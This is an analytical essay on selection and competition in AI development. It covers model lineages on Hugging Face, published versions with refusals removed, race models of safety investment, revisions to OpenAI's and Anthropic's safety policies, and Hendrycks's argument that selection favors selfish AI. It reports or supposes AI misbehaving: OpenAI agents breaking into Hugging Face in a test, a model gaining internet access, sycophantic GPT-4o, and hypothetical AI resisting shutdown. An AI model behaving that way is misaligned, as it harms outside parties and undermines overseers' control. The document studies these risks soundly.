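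The trees contained 191,072 pairs of a parent and a fine-tuned child, and about 120 million pairs of siblings, from which the researchers drew samples. Relatives were more alike than random pairs of models, and siblings were more like each other than like their parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite. If each child changed a random 10% of its parent's traits, it would share 90% of them with the parent, but two siblings would share only about 81%. If every child changed the same 10% in the same way, siblings would share all their traits. People who fine-tune a model therefore seem to change its record in similar ways. Part of the similarity may come from record-keeping, since siblings carry a tag with their parent's name and the parent does not.

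Changes from parent to child, deliberate or not, belong to the transmission term of the Price equation, so this resemblance is not evidence of selection. Under selection, models with some traits would have more users or descendants than models with others. Laufer and colleagues' results on single traits also compare parents with children, so testing for selection requires other data.

### Licenses, languages and documentation

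A modified copy had a different license from the model it was made from in 15% of 320,065 cases. For each pair of common licenses, the researchers noted which one more often replaced the other, then looked for a single order of licenses that matched as many of these directions as possible. The best order matched 132 of 140 directions, or 94%. The best order for random data would also match more than half, but not close to 94%.

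Restrictive company licenses tended to come early in the order and more permissive ones late. Google's Gemma license, for example, requires anyone who passes on a modified model to include the same terms, which forbid uses such as pornography. When a modified Gemma model had a different license, that license was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such restrictions.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure toward openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. But uploaders may also put their usual license on everything, which would be a copying bias. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced models into software applications and found a pattern that fits this second explanation. Applications built on permissively licensed models kept a permissive license 92% of the time, and nearly all applications built on restricted models also ended up with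 a permissive one. Licenses written specially for AI models survived in only 0.4% of cases, though *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) puts the figure at 4.2%. Permissive licenses thus work like the attractors in chains of copied texts, since most applications end up with one whatever the model's original license. Some of these changes are allowed, because developers can often license their own code differently if they include the model's terms.

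Base models often list many languages, while their descendants list one or a few, usually English. Developers probably make this change deliberately when they fine-tune a model on English text for an English product. The language tag records only what the developer claims, so the model may still understand the other languages. Laufer and colleagues infer a strong market for English, but to support this they would need to show that English-only models gain more users or descendants. Changes of task, which occurred in 23% of cases, are even more likely to be deliberate, since people often fine-tune a model to give it a new task.

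Documentation gives the clearest evidence of a copying bias. A model card is a page that describes a model's purpose, performance and limits. Parent models' cards were about twice as long as those of the models modified from them. About 30% of modified models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Fine-tuning software often writes a short card, and many uploaders apparently leave it unchanged.

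Users do not seem to prefer short cards. Among 66,909 models, Wu and colleagues found a median card length of 451 words for the most downloaded 10% and 234 words for the least downloaded 80%. If users' choices had any effect, they favored longer cards, so selection and copying would have worked in opposite directions, as they did in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market. The evidence for such selection is weak, because well-known companies may attract users for other reasons and also write longer cards, and owners may add to a card after a model becomes popular. The sample also left out models with fewer than two likes, which are the great majority.

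### Which models people download and build on

Many people get an open model from someone other than its developer. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analyzed downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. One group that mainly repackages other developers' models, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of the downloads, compared with 9.6% for the Chinese developer DeepSeek and 4.6% for Alibaba's Qwen. Three such groups together had more than 22%. *Darwin Family* (2026) reports that, for one set of merged models, other people's releases, mostly compressed copies, accounted for about two-thirds of some 96,600 downloads.

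Selection is easiest to see in developers' choice of which model to build on. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked new fine-tuned models and adapters, excluding copies that only changed the file format. Meta's Llama was the parent of 44% of them in August 2024 and 11% in February 2026. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% over roughly the same period. These figures don't show which trait developers rewarded, since Qwen offered many small models and also performed well. Most new fine-tuned models now inherit Qwen's weights, along with any unnoticed traits.

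Popularity is a poor guide to quality among modified copies. In *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) tested more than 2,000 models from four family trees. One rarely downloaded descendant of Llama 3.1 8B solved 96.0% of a set of math problems, while the best popular version solved 83.2%. The top score among hundreds is partly luck, and some developers may have trained on the test questions, but luck alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 13 points. More than 90% of the overlooked models had no documentation of the skill they excelled at. Good models may therefore go unnoticed because developers often leave only short, automatically generated model cards.

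### Models that refuse less

Developers usually train open models to refuse some harmful requests, and other people publish versions that refuse less. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs counted 3,471 such models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies. Together they make up about 0.4% of the site's public models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports a similar number, 11,598, among more than 700,000 language models, or at most 1.7%. 10a Labs searched for models by keyword and classified the results with GPT-5, but did not measure how accurate the classification was.

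Their share of use is harder to estimate. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports an average of 15,461 downloads per model, but the tenth most popular had about 2.6 million, so a typical model had far fewer than the average. Neither study reports what share of all downloads went to these models.

People deliberately remove refusals from these models, so the change itself is not a result of selection. But some of the altered models spread much more than others. Other people made about 1,800 compressed copies of one producer's 192 models, or more than nine per model, compared with an average of 2.4. Three accounts made 52% of all the compressed copies, and the largest takes requests from users, so demand can affect which models it copies.

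The developer of an open model cannot withdraw it as OpenAI withdrew its flattering update of GPT-4o. 10a Labs concludes that removing an original model hardly reduces its availability. One of the three large accounts, with 936 compressed copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs says these models survive as copies elsewhere but does not report how many it found, which would help test its conclusion.

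### An ecology or many breeders?

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish two ways in which AI could evolve. In a breeder scenario, people control reproduction and set the selection criteria. In an ecosystem scenario, systems reproduce without human control and the environment determines which ones persist. They argue that the copying of open models "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology", because copying takes few resources and many people affect which models spread.

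In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes this passage and replies that many people with different aims are still breeders, just as medieval farmers were when they bred crops and dogs without a central program. He also expects different aims to produce different kinds of AI, as they produced many breeds of dog.

Both sides agree that nobody controls the whole process, so the dispute is partly about words. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators cannot easily use the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

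| Question | Expected with many breeders | Expected in an ecology | Evidence from Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts a copy? | People who want the model | Often software, with no person deciding | Mostly people, with some automatic conversion |
| How do descendants of one model differ? | According to their developers' aims | Less, because traits that help copying spread everywhere | Records become more alike, but behavior is unknown |
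| What happens when developers' preferences change? | Old lineages lose descendants | Old lineages keep spreading | Llama lost most of its share to Qwen |
| What happens to traits that developers dislike? | They decline once people notice them | They spread if they help copying | No data |

The rapid move from Llama to Qwen supports Boudry's view, because it shows that developers could abandon a lineage that had a large head start. The resemblance among sibling models does not rule out the diversity he expects, because it concerns only their records, and very different models could have similar records.

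Some models are copied without anyone currently choosing them. Longpre and colleagues found that old models had a disproportionate number of downloads because outdated software keeps loading them automatically. One widely used program downloads a small Meta model, OPT-125M, whenever it runs certain tests. No one makes modified versions from these downloaded copies, so the downloads don't cause models to evolve.

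On present evidence, "many breeders" is the better description, since people still decide to make and publish most modified models. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) points out that breeding can go wrong too, because people judge complex systems by their behavior in tests and can miss rare failures. The first developer also loses control of the copies under either description.

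A better test would measure behavior as well as records. Researchers could measure sycophancy in a base model and its fine-tuned descendants, then count each model's own descendants. If only developers of companion chatbots built on the flattering models, that would look like breeding. If developers who wanted accurate medical or coding assistants also built on them, it would look more like an ecology. Boudry could still call this unconscious breeding, which he says was common among farmers, so researchers would learn most from what happened after developers found out about the flattery. Breeders who wanted accuracy would stop building on those models, while in an ecology the models would keep spreading.

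## Safety commitments of AI companies under competition

A company that keeps its weights private controls who can copy its models, but it still has rivals. Competition may change how the company works, including how long it tests a model and what would make it stop training one. The leading developers publish some of these practices as safety policies, so outsiders can track changes to the policies.

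Competition could make companies less careful in two ways. Careful firms may take longer to release products, lose customers and shrink, while other firms copy the ones that grow. Or managers may expect this and loosen their own rules before they lose any customers. Only the careful firms' loss of market share is selection. If every firm halved its testing and market shares stayed the same, the selection term of the Price equation would be zero, even though the whole industry had become less careful.

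A credible agreement among rivals could quickly restore caution that managers gave up out of fear, because it would change what those managers expect from competitors, but it would do little for careful firms that had already gone out of business.

### When firms copy the most successful

*To regulate or not* (Han and colleagues, 2019) models how competition selects among firms' practices. Firms race through a series of development steps. Careful firms pay for safety at each step and move slowly, while reckless firms save that money and move faster but risk a setback to themselves. Firms then tend to imitate those that earned more.

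Suppose a careful firm needs three years to reach a prize worth 60, and a reckless one needs two. Firms that finish together split the prize. If a reckless winner has a setback, nobody gets the prize. The table shows each firm's average gain per year, leaving out the smaller costs and income along the way.

| Chance of a setback | Careful firm against a careful one | Reckless firm against a careful one | Careful firm against a reckless one | Reckless firm against a reckless one |
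|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 24 | 0 | 12 |
| 50% | 10 | 15 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 80% | 10 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

With a 20% risk, firms earn more when both are reckless than when both are careful, so they have no reason to want caution. The public might still want it, because the model includes only the firms' own losses. With a 50% risk, two careful firms earn more than two reckless ones, but each can gain by being reckless whatever the other does, so recklessness spreads and the firms all end up poorer.

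With an 80% risk, the result depends on how many firms are careful to begin with, just as the success of a keyboard can depend on how many people already use it. If firms meet at random and a share x of them is careful, a careful firm earns 10x on average and a reckless one earns 6x + 3(1 − x). Careful firms earn more only if x is above 3/7, or about 43%. Below that share, caution dies out, even though all the firms would be better off if they were all careful.

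Customers can make firms more likely to stay careful. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a version of the model in which customers may find out that a firm ignored safety and refuse to adopt its product. Suppose the risk of a setback is 50%, and customers expose 60% of the reckless firms that avoid one, so that those firms lose the prize. A reckless firm then keeps the prize with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, as in the last row of the table. At that probability, careful behavior can persist if enough firms start out careful.

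### When firms look ahead

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), models firms that adjust their safety in advance. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model. Each firm has a capability, which is the speed it could reach without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its system will not cause a disaster if it wins. Safety slows the firm down, so the firm with the highest capability minus safety wins. A firm receives 1 if it wins without a disaster and 1 − e if a rival does, where e measures how much the firm minds losing. If there is a disaster, every firm receives 0.

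Suppose the leading firm has a capability of 0.7, its rival has 0.5, and e is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the rival chooses 0.2, so both have a speed of 0.3, and the leader wins ties. If the leader chose more safety, it would lose to a rival with a safety level of only 0.2 and get 0.1 instead of 0.4. The rival gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by losing to the safer leader. It could win by choosing a safety level slightly below 0.2, but it would then get slightly less than 0.2. Neither firm gains by changing its choice, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

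When the firms know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety in general is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

| Leader's advantage in capability | Safety if e = 1 | Safety if e = 0.5 | Safety if e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The leading firm remains fully cautious only if its lead is at least as large as e, which measures how much each firm minds the other winning. A windfall clause, a promise to share extremely large profits, is meant to reduce e by making losing less painful. Extra competitors make full caution less likely by narrowing the lead. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, the best firm leads the second by 0.2 on average when there are two firms and by 0.1 when there are five.

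In this model, caution can disappear without anyone going bankrupt or copying anyone else. An experiment suggests that people also react to their position in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. A company's board may behave differently, because it has more time to think and more to lose than a player in a game.

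Models give different results on whether secrecy makes firms more cautious. In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, firms take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. One likely reason for the difference is that firms in Armstrong's model choose only once, while two firms that want to slow down together over several years each need to see whether the other is doing so.

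### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes how the company tracks and prepares for dangerous abilities in its models, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. In its revision of April 15, 2025, OpenAI wrote that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

The company attached conditions to this clause. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

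OpenAI presented the clause as a way to respond to shifts among leading developers. This has some logic, because refusing dangerous help in ChatGPT prevents less harm if anyone can already get the same help from a rival's model. But the clause lets the least careful developer influence the standards of the others. Several companies could each conclude that their own adjustment added little risk, even if the adjustments together added a lot. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of a separate change that made tests for disinformation voluntary.

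The clause is a written example of a firm planning to react to its rivals. It does not show that OpenAI had lost business through caution or that a rival had already released such a system.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarizes the original promise as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were stricter for more capable models.

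Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a record of changes. The table shows the main ones since the start of 2025.

| Date | Version | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Anthropic no longer promises to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | At this level, misuse by people who get around safeguards is likelier than theft |
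| February 2026 | 3.0 | Anthropic separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry | A company that pauses alone may leave the field to less careful rivals |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | The policy states more clearly that Anthropic may still choose to pause | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Automated AI research does not cross the danger threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing | The threshold is meant to catch dramatic self-improvement |

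Version 3.0 was the most important change to Anthropic's safety policy. Under it, Anthropic promises more disclosure but less restraint than before. The company still describes what it thinks every developer should do to keep catastrophic risk low, but says it cannot commit to doing this alone. Its own safety goals are now public targets, and it promises to grade its own progress toward them. It must also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

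Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite when it released version 3.0. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. US politics had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to build some safeguards, such as security against the most capable foreign intelligence services, which the research organization RAND considered "currently not possible".

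Competition was therefore only part of the explanation. A company without rivals would also struggle with ambiguous tests and with security that nobody knows how to build, but it could wait until these problems were solved. Anthropic says in its policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The policy also says that this situation "has not yet arisen". By its own account, Anthropic changed course in anticipation, before less careful rivals had overtaken it. It had introduced ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost, and in September 2026 the media scholar Dave Karpf still described it as winning the AI race, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). This suits the explanation that firms act on what they expect much better than the explanation that competition selects reckless firms, although Anthropic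 is not an impartial source on its own motives.

Anthropic kept some commitments that depend on its rivals. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make this case, Anthropic will match their standard, delaying its own models if necessary.

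Under this commitment, Anthropic would act like the leader in Armstrong's model, which uses its lead to improve safety. But the policy contains no binding promise for a close race against careless rivals, where the model predicts the least caution. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the commitment for a clear leader may seldom apply.

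### Whether caution can pay

Amodei also argues that competition can make companies more careful, in what he calls a race to the top. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's first policy. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish such frameworks. Safety practices can evidently spread among companies even when they cost money.

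Job candidates may help select which safety practices AI companies adopt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) responds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so rivals may get a false idea of what attracts recruits. He also objects that a company that leads the race in order to set an example encourages others to race.

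Customers may also reward caution. The policy analyst Will Rinehart argues that better alignment can help sell a model. Businesses have good reason to prefer a model that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files. Anthropic's commercial success shows that a company with an elaborate safety policy can prosper, but not that the policy caused the success, since customers may have liked its models for their programming skills.

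Rinehart's argument works best for failures that customers can see. ChatGPT's users quickly noticed that a version of GPT-4o was flattering them, and OpenAI withdrew it. But protecting a model's weights from spies doesn't improve the answers customers get. If companies with reliable models also tend to have good security, customers who choose reliable models will favor companies with good security too. If the two are unrelated, companies can save money on security without losing sales.

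Courts can make companies pay for harm to people who are not their customers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. California sued in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The lawsuit may not lead to a penalty, and courts can award damages only after harm has occurred. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep companies liable for harm, but neither believes that liability is enough.

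### Companies that stopped training

In 2026 two leading developers interrupted or delayed their own work while competing with other companies. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, Axios, August 2026). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

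*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes changes to OpenAI's safety practices. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. These rules are stricter than before, so the company's practices have not moved steadily toward less caution.

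The interruption had little visible effect on OpenAI's competitive position. About six weeks after it ended, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis ranked second among all models. A firm can apparently stop for less than two weeks without falling far behind, at least when an incident gives it an obvious reason. This is weak evidence about whether it could stop for a year.

Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company used the time to improve security and alignment, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay would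 use up about half of a three-month lead.

Investors did not appear to object to the announcement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's price is weak evidence of investors' views, especially for a company that had been publicly traded for less than two weeks.

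### Proposals to slow everyone down

Firms that fear losing ground by slowing down alone may still welcome a rule that slows everyone. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

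The think tank IFP later examined the letter, which by then had more than 1,300 signatories. IFP found empirical support for rapid progress toward automated AI research, but thought it much less clear how much this automation would speed up AI development or what risks it would bring. It still supported some preparation.

In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom and that companies had to slow the improvement of their models. His November essay outlined a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the leading developers.

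Under the speed limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a more capable model before using it in research to make future models more capable. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The gap gives a rough idea of how much more a company will recommend for everyone than accept for itself.

Several critics consider even this plan too weak. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that AI, once it can improve itself, might need six more generations to become extremely capable. A 14-day wait for each generation would add only 84 days in total, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add about a year to a year and a half.

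Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that many years of slowdown are necessary. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an agreement between countries will probably be necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate the agreement. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The race models apply to countries as well as companies, so a law that binds only American firms would solve only part of the problem.

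Other critics distrust the motive. In September, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). After the November essay, he called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit (Axios, December 2026, *AI leaders beg*).

Sacks is right that companies can slow down by themselves, and two of them have done so for days or weeks. His question has less force for a slowdown of months, during which a firm could lose its lead. The charge of regulatory capture is plausible because limiting every company's pace would tend to preserve their current ranking, and Anthropic is near the top. Karpf, who favors regulation, also objects to letting the industry police itself. But in his essay, Amodei asks Congress to let states pass stricter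 laws and to keep companies liable even if they comply with federal rules. A company that wanted only protection would be unlikely to ask for either. A fair test would be whether the final law burdens new competitors more than it burdens Anthropic.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the response to Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly. The federal government has preferred voluntary agreements. On September 29, 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

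*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* applies its race model to this accord and suggests why an agreement among companies may not be enough. It divides the pressure to race into three parts: firms want their income sooner, they want to beat their rivals, and they would not bear all the harm from a disaster. An agreement that every firm kept could remove the wish to beat rivals, but the firms would still decide how much risk other people bear.

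### The US government as a selector

A government can decide which models stay on the market. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that in May 2026 the three companies agreed to give the US government early versions of their models to assess before release. In June, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement.

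On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports one analysis that calls the result a licensing system in practice.

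The government could remove a model faster than customers could by switching away from it. But a short withdrawal has little effect on selection if the models return unchanged and the main rival also faces restrictions. Anthropic still went public in November with a record-breaking debut. The government's action probably affected developers' expectations more, because any company planning a release now has to consider whether officials might stop it.

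Whether this makes companies more careful depends on what officials reward. Developers have a reason to build strong safeguards if officials approve models that have them, but if approval depends on political favor, developers will do better to invest in good relations with the administration. The Information reported in November 2026 that the government would not disclose details of the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Without those details, outsiders cannot tell which trait the framework selects for, and a developer whose model passes may not know what to repeat in the next one.

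## The argument that competition will favor AI systems that harm people

Competition could change AI systems as well as the companies that build them. If dangerous systems spread faster than safe ones, they could become common even though nobody wants them.

Samuel Butler raised this worry in June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. In a newspaper article, "Darwin among the Machines", he predicted that machines would come to rule the world and that people would be to them "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected the machines to be kind, because they would still depend on people. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), point out that many early predictions of this kind relied on a mistaken idea of evolution as progress toward perfection.

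Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes the case without that idea, and without Butler's hope that the machines will go on needing us. His argument has four premises:

1. AI development meets the conditions for selection.
2. Competition among companies and countries makes this selection strong.
3. Selection tends to favor selfish traits.
4. Human countermeasures will not reliably stop it.

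If all four are true, the most influential AI systems of the future will tend to be selfish. Hendrycks uses the word in its evolutionary sense, for a trait that helps its bearer propagate at the expense of others, whether or not the bearer intends this. For example, a male lion that kills another male's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, though he has no plan to spread his genes. Such killings cause about a quarter of cub deaths.

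Few critics dispute the first premise. Most of the dispute is about which traits selection will favor. Hendrycks concludes that the only open question is how intense the selection will be, but the conditions for selection don't determine its direction either.

### How strong the selection is

Hendrycks expects selection among AI systems to be strong if they adapt quickly, exist in many varieties and face intense competition. As evidence that competition already erodes safety, he compares three generations of AI. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. In the 2010s, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had neither planned nor predicted. Each generation performed better than the last, but people understood less about how it worked.

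This history shows that developers gave up transparency to get better performance, but not that the newer systems are more selfish, since a system can be hard to understand without promoting its own spread. Another of Hendrycks's examples counts against his argument. Microsoft's monopoly gave its browser, Internet Explorer, a large advantage, and users could not remove it from their computers. They still abandoned it once it became slow, unreliable and insecure.

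The speed of selection depends heavily on the length of a generation. Suppose 1% of AI agents have a selfish trait that makes them multiply 5% faster per generation than the others. Agents with the trait will make up half the population after about 94 generations. If developers release four generations a year, this takes more than 23 years, and people have plenty of time to notice. If the agents produce a new generation every hour, it takes less than four days. Hendrycks has the second situation in mind when he writes that AI systems might one day modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour.

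In the same example, people would need to remove about 5% of the selfish agents in every generation to stop the selfish share from growing. This could be difficult because they would have to find those agents within the hour.

### Why selection might favor selfishness

Hendrycks argues that agents with weaker constraints have more options. An agent told never to break the law has to pass up every illegal profit, but one told only not to get caught can break the law when it is unlikely to be caught. If breaking a law earns a company $100,000 and the fine is $1 million, the company profits on average as long as the chance of being caught is below 10%.

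Animals and people often help one another, so Hendrycks also considers whether selection could make AI systems generous to people. One mechanism is kin selection. A gene for helping a relative can spread if

r × b > c

where r is how closely the two are related, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring. Siblings have an r of 0.5, so an animal that gives up one offspring to let its sibling raise three more meets the condition, because 0.5 × 3 is greater than 1. People and AI systems share no such ancestry, so r is close to zero and no benefit is large enough. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.)

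Reciprocity, in which one side helps because it expects help in return, would last only while people had something to offer AI systems. AI systems far more capable than people might cooperate with one another and leave people out, just as people rarely make deals with ravens. Groups that cooperate can outcompete groups that don't, but a group of AI systems might do better without human members.

Hendrycks is also unwilling to rely on intelligent systems becoming moral by themselves. This would reliably protect people only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, those truths are good for people, and AI systems choose to act on them.

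### The domestication reply

These mechanisms explain how helpful behavior can evolve when nobody controls breeding. Boudry and Friederich point out that people can also breed animals for it. Dog breeders have favored meek and obedient dogs for many generations, and have often killed aggressive ones or kept them from reproducing. Dogs vary, inherit their temperament and differ in how many puppies they have, so selection acts on them as it does on lions, but it made them nearly the opposite of selfish because people chose which dogs bred.

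Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. He defines it broadly enough to include breeding when he argues that it applies to AI, then predicts that AI will have the traits it produces in the wild. They call AI systems domesticated because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. Domesticated systems could still be dangerous, since an army could breed AI systems to kill, as people have bred dogs to fight.

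Hendrycks anticipated the objection in an appendix. He argues that it makes little difference that people nominally do the selecting, because competition leaves them little real choice and they select what keeps them competitive. For example, military commanders might believe that giving AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10% risk of losing control of them, but that refusing means certain defeat. They may accept the risk even though none of them wants uncontrollable weapons.

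People who select AI systems can be well informed about one trait and "blind" to another. OpenAI's managers could see that users liked the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, but they had no test that measured how much the model flattered people. Buyers in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market paid for answers without checking them. Domestication protects people only from harmful traits that selectors notice and have a reason to reject.

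The word "selfish" causes a similar problem. Hendrycks applies it to an AI system that takes over a task and leaves people jobless, and to one so charming that its users would protest if someone switched it off. Markets probably already favor some systems that are selfish in this broad sense. But it doesn't follow that those systems will resist being switched off, because a popular translation program can be selfish in this sense without wanting anything. Boudry and Friederich count an AI system that understands its own situation as selfish only if it wants to go on existing regardless of what its designers want.

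### How Darwinian AI development is

Boudry and Friederich compare AI development with evolution in the wild using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces". Each dimension of such a space is one way in which a process can be more or less like textbook natural selection. The dimensions include how accurate copying is, whether small changes have small effects on fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck.

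AI development differs from evolution by natural selection in several ways. Random errors in copying DNA supply new variation in plants and animals, at a rate of at most about one error per 10 billion base pairs. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so most variation in AI models comes from deliberate changes. Animals inherit their genes from one or two parents, while AI developers borrow ideas from many rivals at once. Natural selection mostly proceeds by small steps, but engineers can replace a whole design because they partly understand what the new one will do.

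Boudry and Friederich argue that selection "loses traction" as developers share improvements across lineages. Sharing makes lineages harder to trace, but it can also spread a trait faster. Bacteria, for example, often become resistant to antibiotics by picking up genes from unrelated bacteria. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how an AI system might similarly predict which ability it needs to survive and then find code that provides it. So a process can be less Darwinian in Godfrey-Smith's sense and still change a population quickly.

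The most important dimension for Boudry and Friederich is how far intelligent agents direct the process. They expect natural selection to matter less as AI improves, because a superintelligent system could design its successors and would have no reason to leave them to trial and error. This is a good objection to Hendrycks's mechanism, but they acknowledge that it offers little reassurance, because a system that designs its own successors might also harm people.

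### Airliners and nuclear reactors

Airliners became much safer as airlines competed for passengers, which is evidence against the claim that competition generally makes technologies more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich explain that passengers care about safety, and that a serious failure can ruin a company. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, investigators found security failures at the airline, and costly settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

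Nuclear power is their other example. Early critics predicted that companies would cut corners to build cheap reactors quickly. Reactors became safer instead, and nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting accidents.

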